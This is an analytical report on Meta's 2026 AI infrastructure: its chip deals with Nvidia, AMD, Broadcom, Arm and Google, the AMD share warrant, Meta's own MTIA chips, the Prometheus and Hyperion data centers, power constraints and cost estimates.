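In its report for the quarter to April 26, 2026, Nvidia warned that publicly announced plans to buy its products are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes". It also listed canceled and deferred orders among its risks. The warning is general and doesn't mention Meta. Nvidia places orders with its own suppliers that it can't cancel, sometimes more than a year ahead, so it can be left with unsold chips if a large customer changes its mind.

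Meta's accounts don't show how much it agreed to buy from Nvidia. Any firm orders for Nvidia servers should be included in the $237.7 billion of non-cancelable contracts that Meta reported at the end of March, but that total also covers many other commitments.

Nvidia's obligations are just as unclear. Neither company said that Nvidia had guaranteed Meta any quantity, price or priority over other customers, although Axios described Meta as "locking in" scarce chips while Blackwell GPUs were on back order. A reliable place in line would be a good reason to sign a long agreement.

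### The October expansion

On October 26, 2026, Nvidia announced that it and Meta would expand their work together on Muse, Meta's family of AI models and agents. Meta "intends to expand" its deployment of Nvidia infrastructure, including Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs, and "will also deploy" Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField-4. The companies will "consider" two further products, for running agents safely and monitoring their behavior.

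So Nvidia used the weaker verb for the GPU systems, which are almost certainly the most expensive items on the list. The stronger verb for networking may reflect a decision Meta had already made. Two weeks earlier, Dotson reported that Meta was adopting Spectrum-6, Nvidia's newest Ethernet switch chip, for the network that will connect its Vera Rubin systems. Each chip can carry 102.4 terabits, or about 12.8 trillion bytes, per second.

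BlueField-4 is a processor that moves data between a server, the network and storage, so that the CPU doesn't have to. Meta hadn't mentioned it in February. It is useful for agents because a model working on a long task builds up a lot of temporary data about what it has read, and recalculating that data at every step would waste GPU time. In January, Nvidia (2026) introduced a storage system built around BlueField-4 to hold this data.

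The status of the Vera CPUs changed the most. In February, Meta had tested them and might deploy them on a large scale in 2027. By October, Nvidia wrote of expanding their deployment, which suggests that Meta was already using some. Nvidia gave no number or date for the expansion, and no quantity for the Vera Rubin systems.

Some of the coverage omitted the word "intends". 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026) reported that Meta "commits" to expanding all four products. The $3 billion is what Nvidia agreed to pay for new Meta shares, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, introduced the news under a headline about "a $3bn deal", which makes the sum look like the price of the chips.

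## Why does Meta also buy chips from AMD, Broadcom and others?

One week after the Nvidia announcement, Meta agreed to buy AI chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. By mid-April it had also expanded its work with Broadcom on Meta-designed chips and become the lead partner for a new CPU from Arm. Meta has also reportedly signed a contract to rent chips from Google. These deals give Meta cheaper chips for particular jobs and an alternative when it negotiates, but none of them replaces Nvidia. They also leave Meta with several kinds of hardware that aren't always interchangeable.

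| Supplier | Product | Main work at Meta | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs | Inference, with a first batch suited to recommendations | Binding for the first gigawatt |
| Broadcom | MTIA, Meta's own AI chips | Ranking posts and ads, and increasingly generative AI | A commitment of more than 1 gigawatt |
| Arm | AGI CPU | General-purpose work alongside MTIA | Both companies have announced it |
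| Google | TPUs, Google's own AI chips | Developing new AI models | Press reports only |

### Six gigawatts from AMD, one of them binding

On February 24, AMD (2026) announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of its Instinct GPUs over several years and chip generations. The first gigawatt uses a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 design. It comes with AMD CPUs in Helios racks, which the two companies developed together. AMD expected to start shipping in the second half of 2026. Meta already had millions of AMD CPUs and a significant number of earlier Instinct GPUs in its data centers.

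According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first of the "up to" six gigawatts. The other five depend on later orders. People outside the companies know less about the Nvidia deal.

Jon Peddie Research valued the AMD deal at up to $60 billion over five years, while Chapman (2026) wrote in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* that it could exceed $100 billion. The higher estimate fits AMD's guidance better. Its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told investors to expect "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to MarketBeat. Double digits start at $10 billion, so six gigawatts would bring in at least $60 billion, and the word "significant" suggests much more. On the same basis, Meta's binding commitment is worth more than $10 billion.

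### How the share warrant works

AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares, or about 10% of the company, at one cent each. Meta gets them in stages:

1. Meta buys GPUs and pays AMD for them in the usual way.
2. Deliveries release the shares in batches. The first batch requires the shipment of one gigawatt, and the last requires Meta's purchases to reach six.
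3. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, which rise to $600 for the last batch.
4. Meta has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use a batch.
5. Meta then pays one cent a share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million, and can keep the shares or sell them.

Instead of paying the $1.6 million in cash, Meta can give up a few of the shares under AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026). If Meta exercised the warrant for 20 million shares when AMD traded at $300, the cost would be $200,000, so it would give up 667 shares and receive the other 19,999,333.

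The warrant expires on February 23, 2031, and AMD cancels any shares that Meta hasn't earned by then. AMD blacked out the size of each batch, the share prices below $600 and the extra conditions, so outsiders can't calculate how many shares Meta earns from a given delivery.

The warrant works as a rebate. As a hypothetical example, suppose one gigawatt of GPUs costs $15 billion and releases 25 million shares once AMD trades at $200.

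| AMD's share price | Value of Meta's shares | Cost of the GPUs after the rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches $200 | $0 | $15 billion |
| $200 | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $400 | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The more chips Meta buys, the more AMD shares it earns, much like a volume discount. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate". Unlike an ordinary discount, the warrant has a value that Meta can't know in advance. Its cost also falls on AMD's existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company, whereas an ordinary discount would reduce the cash AMD receives.

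At $600 a share, the full warrant would give Meta a rebate worth $96 billion, close to the higher estimate for the whole order. But if 160 million shares are about 10% of AMD, that share price values the company at roughly $960 billion, and its other shareholders might accept owning a smaller percentage in return for reaching that value. Meta's stake would be somewhat below 10%, because the warrant creates new shares. AMD also granted OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a right to 160 million shares on similar terms in October 2025.

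Meta still pays AMD's invoices in cash, so the rebate should not reduce its reported capex. Selling the shares later would bring in cash but wouldn't raise free cash flow, because Meta's definition excludes proceeds from investments.

### A GPU cut down for recommendations

The first gigawatt will use a custom version of the MI450. It has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a third of the normal amount, according to Shilov (2026) in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) reports that Meta's version has half as much computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, with eight layers in each stack instead of twelve. Half the stacks with two-thirds of the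 layers gives one-third of the memory.

The design suits recommendation models, which look up stored descriptions of users, posts and ads in very large tables. The lookups are small and scattered. CPUs do much of this work, and their slower, cheaper memory can hold the tables. A smaller GPU gives Meta more CPU power relative to GPU power.

Large language models, which generate text, have nearly the opposite needs. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token the model generates. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of parameters per token and the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second, one user can get at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. A model that doesn't fit in one GPU's memory also has to be split across several GPUs.

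Ma and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call Meta's choice of design a disaster. They report that Meta's recommendation teams chose it before Meta formed TBD Lab, the group that builds its most advanced models, and that the lab has no interest in it. They therefore expect Meta to buy far fewer AMD chips. They are openly campaigning to change the design, and their prediction may be too strong. Meta has plenty of recommendation work for the first gigawatt, and it could order standard GPUs for the other five.

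### Meta's own chips

Meta calls its own chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. In March 2026, it reported that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, which help choose the posts and ads people see (Meta, 2026). In October, *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) still described the family's purpose as ranking and recommendation.

Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Meta develop its own chips. Meta (2026) announced in April that they would work together on chip design, packaging (joining several pieces of silicon into one component) and networking. The agreement includes a commitment of more than 1 gigawatt, with several more gigawatts to follow. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, left Meta's board because of the size of the deal and became an adviser on Meta's chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) makes the chips.

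Meta is trying to release a new chip about every six months, whereas the industry usually takes one to two years. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) explains that this pace relies on building each chip from smaller pieces called chiplets, so engineers can improve one piece without redesigning the rest. The three newest chips also fit the same racks.

| Chip | Main use | Meta's plan in March 2026 | Later reports |
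|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | Already in production | None |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendations | Lab tests finished, deployment to follow | Manufacturing from September 2026, if this is "Iris" |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment in early 2027 | In testing in September, deployment in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment in 2027 | Still planned for 2027 |

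Meta expects memory speed to rise 4.5 times and computing speed 25 times from the 300 chip to the 500. The computing figure overstates the improvement because it compares 8-bit arithmetic on the old chip with less precise 4-bit arithmetic on the new one. Meta says memory speed is the better guide for inference.

News reports referred to the later chips by code names. In July, Paul, Cherney and Nellis's *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* described an internal memo about a chip named Iris, which had passed six weeks of testing without major problems. Iris is presumably the MTIA 400, since the 300 was already in production and the 450 has a different code name, Arke. By September, Meta was testing Arke, and 界面's *Meta计划明年上半年部署新款自研AI芯片* (2026) reported that Meta planned to deploy it in the first half of 2027. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips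 in 2027* (2026) reported that another chip, Astrid, would follow that same year, so the schedule had barely changed since March.

Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* cites an early 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Meta had scrapped Olympus, its most advanced training chip, after design problems. Ma and colleagues add that Olympus was meant to use GPU technology from Rivos, a startup Meta had bought for more than $2.5 billion. They say the hardware design was too aggressive and the software was far from ready. A new project with Rivos technology, Phoebe, will not reach the factory until 2028, and some people at Meta doubt that it ever will.

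### Google's TPUs and Arm's CPU

Evidence for the Google deal comes from press reports. On February 26, The Information, citing a person involved in the talks, reported that Meta had signed a multiyear, multibillion-dollar contract to rent Google's TPUs for developing new AI models. Meta and Google declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) said Meta would use the chips to both train and run large language models.

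If the report is right, Meta's payments to Google count as an expense, not capex. That could change, because Meta was also looking into buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

Arm had always licensed its designs to other chipmakers, including Nvidia for Grace. In March, Arm (2026) introduced the AGI CPU, the first data center CPU it designed as a finished product, with Meta as lead partner. Meta (2026) described itself as co-developer and expects the partnership to last several generations. Arm claims the chip delivers more than twice the performance per rack of the usual Intel and AMD designs. It could compete with Nvidia's standalone CPUs for some of the same work, so Meta now has a choice of suppliers for that work too.

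### Why Meta wants several suppliers

Meta said in March that it wanted to diversify its sources, rely less on outside chipmakers and cut costs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026).

A company that can only use Nvidia's chips has to accept Nvidia's price. The AMD warrant is the best public evidence that Meta gains from having an alternative. AMD was trying to catch up with Nvidia, and to win the order it gave Meta the right to buy a tenth of its shares. ABI Research points out that customers like Meta also gain influence over AMD's future products. Whether Nvidia has offered Meta better prices in response is unknown. Nvidia's investors do take the threat seriously. Its shares fell more than 4% in November 2025 after an earlier report that Meta might use TPUs.

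Buying from more suppliers only partly protects Meta from chip shortages. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Meta itself, and all of these chips need high-bandwidth memory from the same few manufacturers. If TSMC or the memory makers can't meet demand, switching from Nvidia to AMD won't solve the problem. Meta can still get a larger share of the total supply by ordering from several companies. It also deals directly with the makers of scarce parts. Paul and colleagues report multiyear agreements with Samsung for memory, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fiber-optic equipment.

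Meta's strongest reason is probably that it can match chips to workloads. Nvidia designs its GPUs for the hardest job, training very large models, so a company that uses them to rank posts pays for abilities it doesn't need. At Meta's scale, even a small saving per request adds up. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027 by Using It's Own MTIA* (Duprey, 2026) cites a bank's estimate of $8.5 billion in savings for one year. That is about 6% of Meta's capex forecast for 2026, a worthwhile saving but too small to support Duprey's description of MTIA as a bet of Meta's "entire AI infrastructure strategy".

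### What the variety costs

Every type of chip needs its own low-level software. Most of Meta's developers write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that began at Meta, and the company reports that the same model can run on GPUs and on MTIA without a rewrite. To support this on MTIA, Meta maintains compilers that translate models into instructions for the chip, a library for communication between chips, drivers, and tools for finding faults. AMD's GPUs use different software, called ROCm, and Nvidia's GPUs use a third set. Meta has built AI agents that write some of the low-level code for MTIA, which should reduce the cost of developing it.

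New hardware takes time to adopt, even when it comes from a familiar supplier. In the July memo, Meta admitted that moving to the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time".

Specialized chips are also harder to move between jobs. If Meta needs less computing power than planned for recommendations and more for language models, it can switch standard GPUs to the new work, but the cut-down AMD GPU will do that work poorly. The AMD GPU would also appeal less to outside customers if Meta decided to sell spare capacity. This is less of a risk with Meta's newest chips, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500, because Meta designed them to handle every type of work, though not equally well.

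If Ma and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are right, Meta has made this kind of costly mistake before. For its first Blackwell racks, it ordered a special version with one GPU per Grace CPU instead of two, again to suit recommendations. They estimate that this raised the total cost of owning and running the system by 14%, for extra CPUs and memory that the language model teams did not use. Meta bought the standard configuration for the next version, which suggests that the special one was not worth repeating.

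Frequent changes of plan can also damage Meta's relationships with its suppliers. Ma and colleagues report that some suppliers now prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's designs because Meta has canceled projects after awarding them. That would weaken one of the main benefits of having many suppliers, which is better access to scarce parts.

### Did the Nvidia deal cast doubt on Meta's own chips?

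On the day of the February announcement, SiliconANGLE argued that Meta's purchase of millions of Nvidia GPUs raised doubts about its in-house hardware. It suggested that Meta might delay a new MTIA training chip due in 2026, and cited a Financial Times report of "technical challenges".

The doubts proved wrong for most of the MTIA program. Less than a month later, Meta had the MTIA 300 in production for training recommendation models. In April it committed to more than 1 gigawatt with Broadcom, and in July it was preparing to manufacture Iris. But the doubts were justified for Olympus, the chip that would have competed most directly with Nvidia's GPUs in training.

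The Nvidia deal was weak evidence about how well MTIA was going. Meta would have needed Nvidia's GPUs even if MTIA had gone perfectly, because it intended Iris to add to its GPUs, not replace them. Meta plans to have 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, and 1 gigawatt of MTIA would be about 7% of that. In its technical account in March, Meta still described training generative models on MTIA as something for the future.

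## What is Meta building, and what will the chips do there?

Meta trained its newest model, Muse Wonder, at Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus is the first of what Meta calls superclusters, groups of linked data center buildings whose chips work as one machine. Meta is building a much larger one, Hyperion, in Louisiana, and another in Texas. It also rents Nvidia chips in other companies' data centers.

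### Prometheus

Two years ago, New Albany was an ordinary data center site that handled web traffic. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account by four Meta engineers, reports that it now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Meta has finished the first phase and wants to reach about one million GPUs.

Prometheus uses two Nvidia Blackwell platforms, GB200 and GB300. The Vera Rubin racks in the February agreement are "arriving soon". Meta's GB200 system is the unusual version with one CPU per GPU, which SemiAnalysis criticized as a costly choice made for recommendation models. Lee and colleagues give a different reason for the design, though the two could both be true. They say it gave each GPU an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection before the rest of the industry had one.

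These racks produce too much heat for fans alone, so liquid flows past the chips and carries it away. In a closed loop, the same liquid cools down and returns, which uses far less water than letting it evaporate. Meta had to fit this equipment into some buildings designed for air cooling. According to Lockwood, each GB200 unit has two racks of computers and four racks of heat exchangers, which pass the heat from the liquid to the air in the room. Two-thirds of the racks therefore do no computing, which Lockwood blames on Meta spending too little on the buildings.

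Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which tracks the site through satellite images and public filings, shows a mix of traditional data centers, buildings owned by the landlords QTS and Vantage, and 18 weatherproof tents. Meta calls the tents "rapid deployment structures". *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) reports that each takes about three months to build.

The tents are faster to build partly because they leave out some equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* noted in 2025 that the design had no backup diesel generators, and suggested that Meta might have to stop some work on the hottest summer days. Stopping would be a serious problem for a server that delivers messages, but a training job can pause and resume later.

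Meta connects the buildings with an extra layer of network switches, which Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) calls backend aggregation. The layer joins two kinds of network, one that schedules data before sending it and one that doesn't. This lets GPUs in a tent exchange results with GPUs in a permanent building some distance away.

### Is it really a gigawatt?

The best outside evidence suggests that the computers at Meta's Prometheus site cannot yet draw a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimates that they could draw 471 megawatts at the end of August 2026. It projects 676 megawatts by the end of November, 868 by July 2027 and 1,022 in the third quarter of 2028.

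Those figures leave out cooling and other overheads. If these add 15%, the whole site would pass 1 gigawatt around the middle of 2027. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Prometheus would come online in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building Massive Gigawatt Data Centers*. Prometheus did come online that year, but probably not at full size.

Meta's descriptions of the finished site as "gigawatt-scale" and as having a million GPUs are also hard to reconcile. Lockwood gives 94 kilowatts for a GB200 rack with 36 GPUs, or about 2.6 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a million GPUs would need about 2.6 gigawatts before cooling, and newer GPUs are unlikely to need much less power each. So if Meta installs a million at Prometheus, the site will need far more than 1 gigawatt, and "gigawatt-scale" is a loose description. But Lee and colleagues describe the million GPUs as "distributed", so the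 count may include chips at some distance from New Albany.

### An interruption every 28 minutes

One failed server can hold up a whole training job because the GPUs depend on one another's results. Engineers therefore regularly save the model's state in a file called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

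"Goodput" is the share of a job's running time spent on useful work, after subtracting time lost in this way. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% for Muse Wonder's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, and more than 90% for reinforcement learning.

They also report an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. A job on 100,000 GPUs uses 100,000 GPU-hours every hour, so at that rate it would be interrupted every 0.47 hours on average, or about every 28 minutes.

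Meta has since raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, partly by fixing firmware, the low-level software inside the equipment. Its target is 100,000, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Register. The same article says the first GPUs at Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 chips.

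| Stage | GPU-hours between interruptions | Interval with 100,000 GPUs | Interval with 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPUs at Prometheus | 192 | 7 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Muse Wonder training | 47,000 | 28 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| After later fixes | 54,000 | 32 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Meta's target | 100,000 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

The last column shows why a million GPUs can't run one job in the old way. At 85% goodput, a job interrupted every 28 minutes loses about four minutes to each interruption, if interruptions cause all the lost time. A job on a million GPUs would usually be interrupted again before it had recovered.

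Meta trains several copies of the model at once on different data and combines what they learn, so most failures don't stop the whole job. When a GPU fails, only the copy that uses it has to repeat the step. The others continue, and the job slows down briefly instead of going back to a checkpoint.

Meta also keeps spare GPUs running. In each group of 72, 64 are at work and eight (11%) are in reserve, so that a spare can take over quickly. If Meta's 85% goodput figure leaves out the spares, only about 76% of the installed GPU time goes into useful pre-training.

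One figure in the ServerNews article conflicts with Meta's. The article reports that interruptions have fallen 99%, to about 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs, which is an average of only 17,500 GPU-hours between interruptions. The two numbers probably cover different dates or different sets of jobs. Meta's target of two interruptions a day roughly matches its target of 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions.

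The connections inside the racks caused much of the trouble. Nvidia's previous systems linked eight GPUs directly, over short distances, while the Blackwell racks link 72. Prometheus has more than 600,000 of these connections, and a slightly weak signal makes a connection restart repeatedly. Meta now stress-tests the racks before use and monitors the connections continuously. Tens of thousands of GPUs starting or stopping together can also overload the electrical equipment.

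### Hyperion and the other large sites

Hyperion is in Richland Parish, a poor rural area in northeastern Louisiana. Meta announced it at the end of 2024 as a $10 billion project. By July 2026 the budget was more than $50 billion, and ServerNews' *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (2026) reports that planned capacity had risen from 2 gigawatts to 5. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had also bought 1,400 acres beyond the original site, which was almost three times the size of Central Park.

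Hyperion's $50 billion almost certainly excludes most of the chips. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) calls it a "baseline infrastructure budget". It works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Prometheus at $17.8 billion for 471 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 gigawatts of working computers would cost around $190 billion. Hyperion's $50 billion for land and buildings is therefore not directly comparable with Meta's yearly capex, which also includes servers.

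Hyperion's start date is less clear. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that it should go online in 2027. But the leases on the campus that Meta's partners own don't begin until 2029, so anything running in 2027 would presumably be a small first part of the site.

A third site is under construction in El Paso, Texas. Meta is developing it with the investment company BlackRock and says it will have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity. Verdict puts the investment at more than $10 billion, which again suggests that the figure covers the buildings but not the GPUs.

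*Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta described plans for four superclusters of more than 1 gigawatt each and expected to nearly double its total infrastructure capacity during the year. The article doesn't name the four. The obvious first three are Prometheus, Hyperion and El Paso, and the fourth is probably Lebanon, Indiana, where Meta began building a 1-gigawatt campus in February 2026.

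Meta's wording is accurate if "building" means still under construction. Only Prometheus was doing substantial computing work by the autumn, and it hadn't reached a gigawatt. The other three are mostly construction sites, and the published figure for El Paso is 1 gigawatt, not more.

The doubling is harder to check because Meta hasn't published a comparable starting figure. Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus alone fit it well, rising 84% from 368 megawatts in January 2026 to a projected 676 in November.

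But Prometheus is a small part of the total. Meta plans to have 14 gigawatts in 2027. If its capacity doubled in both 2026 and 2027, it would go from 3.5 to 7 gigawatts during 2026, and Prometheus would account for about 0.3 of the 3.5 gigawatts added. Most of the growth would have to come from Meta's many other data centers and rented ones. The claim is plausible, given that Meta spent $85.8 billion in nine months, but outsiders can't confirm it.

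### Which chips train and which answer?

Prometheus is mainly a training site. Its GPUs handled pre-training and reinforcement learning for the Muse models, and SemiAnalysis described it as a training cluster in 2025. Meta intends to use it for more than training. *Building Prometheus* says the site's capacity will support "new and existing AI experiences across Meta products", which must include inference.

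Meta has not announced such a division for Hyperion or El Paso. Hoodline's *Meta’s Million-Chip Nvidia Deal Supercharges Columbus-Area AI Buildout* (2026) reported that chips from the February agreement would go to both Prometheus and Hyperion. Lee and colleagues confirm this for Prometheus, and it is likely for Hyperion, but Hoodline's article was partly AI-written, and the companies didn't name any sites in February.

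The work divides more clearly by type of chip than by location. Nvidia's GPUs train and run the largest models, while Meta's own MTIA chips and the first AMD GPUs are mostly for recommendations.

Training and inference need different kinds of sites. Training requires many chips in close communication, but no user is waiting for the result, so a remote site with occasional power cuts is acceptable. Inference can run on small groups of chips with little communication between groups, but it needs to be reliable and fast, which favors several sites spread around the world.

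Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference. To practice a programming task, a model has to write thousands of attempts, which is inference. Other GPUs then train the model by using the attempts' scores to adjust its parameters. If the attempts take longer than expected, engineers will want to move GPUs from training to inference, which is easy only if both use the same kind of chip.

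User demand also changes through the day. GPUs used to answer questions in the evening would have spare capacity at four in the morning, which could be used for training or research. Over a longer period, a company can't know how popular its AI products will be.

That uncertainty is the main reason Meta wants equipment with several uses. On an October 2025 call, Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted to build early in case superintelligence arrives soon (Meta, 2025). If it takes longer, Meta will use "the extra compute to accelerate our core business", which he said could still profitably use much more than it had. In the worst case, Meta would slow construction until it needed the capacity it had already built.

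The argument is strong for ordinary Nvidia GPUs, which can be used to train a model one month and select ads the next. It is weaker for the buildings, because a tent without backup generators is poorly suited to work that users depend on, unless Meta can quickly move that work elsewhere. The argument also depends on each extra GPU for ads earning back its cost, and the gain from each one will shrink at some point as Meta adds more.

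### The data centers Meta rents

Other companies own many of the Nvidia chips Meta uses. In October 2025, Meta's finance chief already expected computing costs, including rented cloud capacity, to be the largest cause of higher expenses in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, has disclosed two contracts with Meta. The first, from September 2025, is worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031. The second, from April 2026, adds about $21 billion through 2032 and includes Vera Rubin systems.

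In November 2025, Nebius, a similar company based in Amsterdam, announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. In March 2026 it announced another, worth up to $27 billion. Of this, $12 billion is for capacity reserved for Meta, which will also be based on Vera Rubin and start in early 2027. The other $15 billion is a maximum, because Nebius can sell that capacity to other customers first and Meta takes what remains.

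The evidence on the two larger cloud companies is weaker. In August 2025, news organizations reported that Meta would pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud services. This deal is separate from the later report about renting Google's own chips. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Meta and Oracle were discussing a contract worth about $20 billion.

The CoreWeave and Nebius contracts add up to at most about $65 billion, but Meta had $454.5 billion of non-cancelable contracts by October, nearly twice the total in March. Some of that increase is for servers and other goods, but Meta probably also has other cloud contracts that aren't public.

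Renting from providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius gets Meta chips sooner, because they have already found buildings and power. But renting doesn't add to the supply of either. The providers need the same GPUs, memory and electricity as Meta, and they also need to make a profit.

### What slows Meta down

Electricity is the clearest limit. Meta put up the tents at Prometheus in months, but they can't run until their power plants are ready. Five had roofs by January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the end of August they looked finished but weren't running, because the gas plant beside them wasn't ready. Another six were complete by then, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until the third quarter of 2028, almost two years later, when a third gas plant should open. It calls that date conservative.

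Meta turned to its own gas plants because a new grid connection can take years. Williams, a gas pipeline company, is building and will run two 200-megawatt plants for Prometheus under a 10-year agreement, according to Cleanview. The first plant had ten turbines by March. Infrared drone imagery from August 31 showed it running at about 69% of capacity, with four of the six tents next to it giving off heat.

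Meta has also signed nuclear power agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo for up to 6.6 gigawatts of new and existing capacity, as CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers* reports. That is several times what Prometheus needs, but TerraPower and Oklo are developing new types of reactor, which won't help with a shortage in 2026 or 2027.

Hyperion needs far more power than gas turbines beside a tent can supply. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, first planned three gas plants costing $3 billion. It now plans ten for the 5-gigawatt plan, to meet a demand about four times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026). Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that in November 2026 Entergy was still preparing to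 ask regulators to approve seven of the ten, and that one of the plants already under construction was over budget.

Construction also takes time. Fortune reported that more than 3,700 people were working at Hyperion in early 2026 and that Meta expected the number to reach 5,000. Epoch AI expects the three Vantage buildings at Prometheus to open about three months apart, between January and July 2027.

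A shortage of memory could slow Meta down even where the buildings and power are ready. Nvidia's newest GPUs each carry 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a million of them would need 288 million gigabytes. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large amounts.

Local opposition is mostly about who pays for the power. A utility normally recovers the cost of a plant from its customers over decades. If Meta uses less electricity than it expects, or leaves, households and other businesses could have to pay the remaining cost. IEEFA, an energy research institute, warns of this risk and also expects the new plants to push up the price of gas. *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (Arbaje, 2026) adds that Meta has kept important information about the project from the public. Entergy disagrees, and one of its vice presidents, Laura Beauchamp, argues that Meta's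 investment will benefit other customers and bring jobs (Gallinaro, 2026, *Entergy*).

The critics are right that the risk exists, but its size depends on the contract between Meta and Entergy, including how long Meta has to keep paying. Ohio limits the same risk by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, according to measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85.

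Stan (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, reports that Hyperion has brought local people both bonuses for teachers and evictions. The construction jobs are temporary, and Meta promised 500 permanent ones under the original plan. Opponents haven't stopped either site so far. Their best chance to delay Hyperion is probably the decision on the seven gas plants, because without the plants Meta would have to find most of the power somewhere else.

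## How much of the 2026 bill goes to Nvidia?

Nvidia will probably receive $35-55 billion of Meta's 2026 capex, or 25-39% of the $140 billion midpoint of Meta's guidance. Neither company publishes the figure, so this estimate is based on the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing, the likely number and price of the GPUs, and Nvidia's sales. All three are uncertain, and the true figure could fall outside the range.

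### What a gigawatt costs

In October 2025, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs about $35 billion. They based this on Nvidia's GB200 rack, a Blackwell system with 72 GPUs. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), they put each rack at $5.9 million: $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion pays for about 5,900 racks, including about $20 billion of computing hardware.

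Nvidia receives most of that $20 billion. Bernstein attributes 39% of the total cost, or about $14 billion, to GPUs alone, according to Briefly's summary of a Business Insider article. The other computing hardware includes CPUs and networking equipment, much of it also Nvidia's, and parts and assembly from other companies. Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell is therefore between $14 billion and $20 billion, probably nearer $20 billion.

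Most of this revenue is gross profit, the amount left after the cost of making the product. Techflie (2025) reports that Bernstein calculated Nvidia keeps nearly 30% of all AI data center spending as gross profit. TD Cowen, another firm, estimates that TSMC, which makes the chips, earns only about $1.3 billion per gigawatt.

The Rubin generation costs more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, that a one-gigawatt data center would cost $47 billion. It would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion for the racks alone. Nvidia's own figure for the whole data center is higher, at $50-60 billion. Bernstein thought this was probably because Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips.

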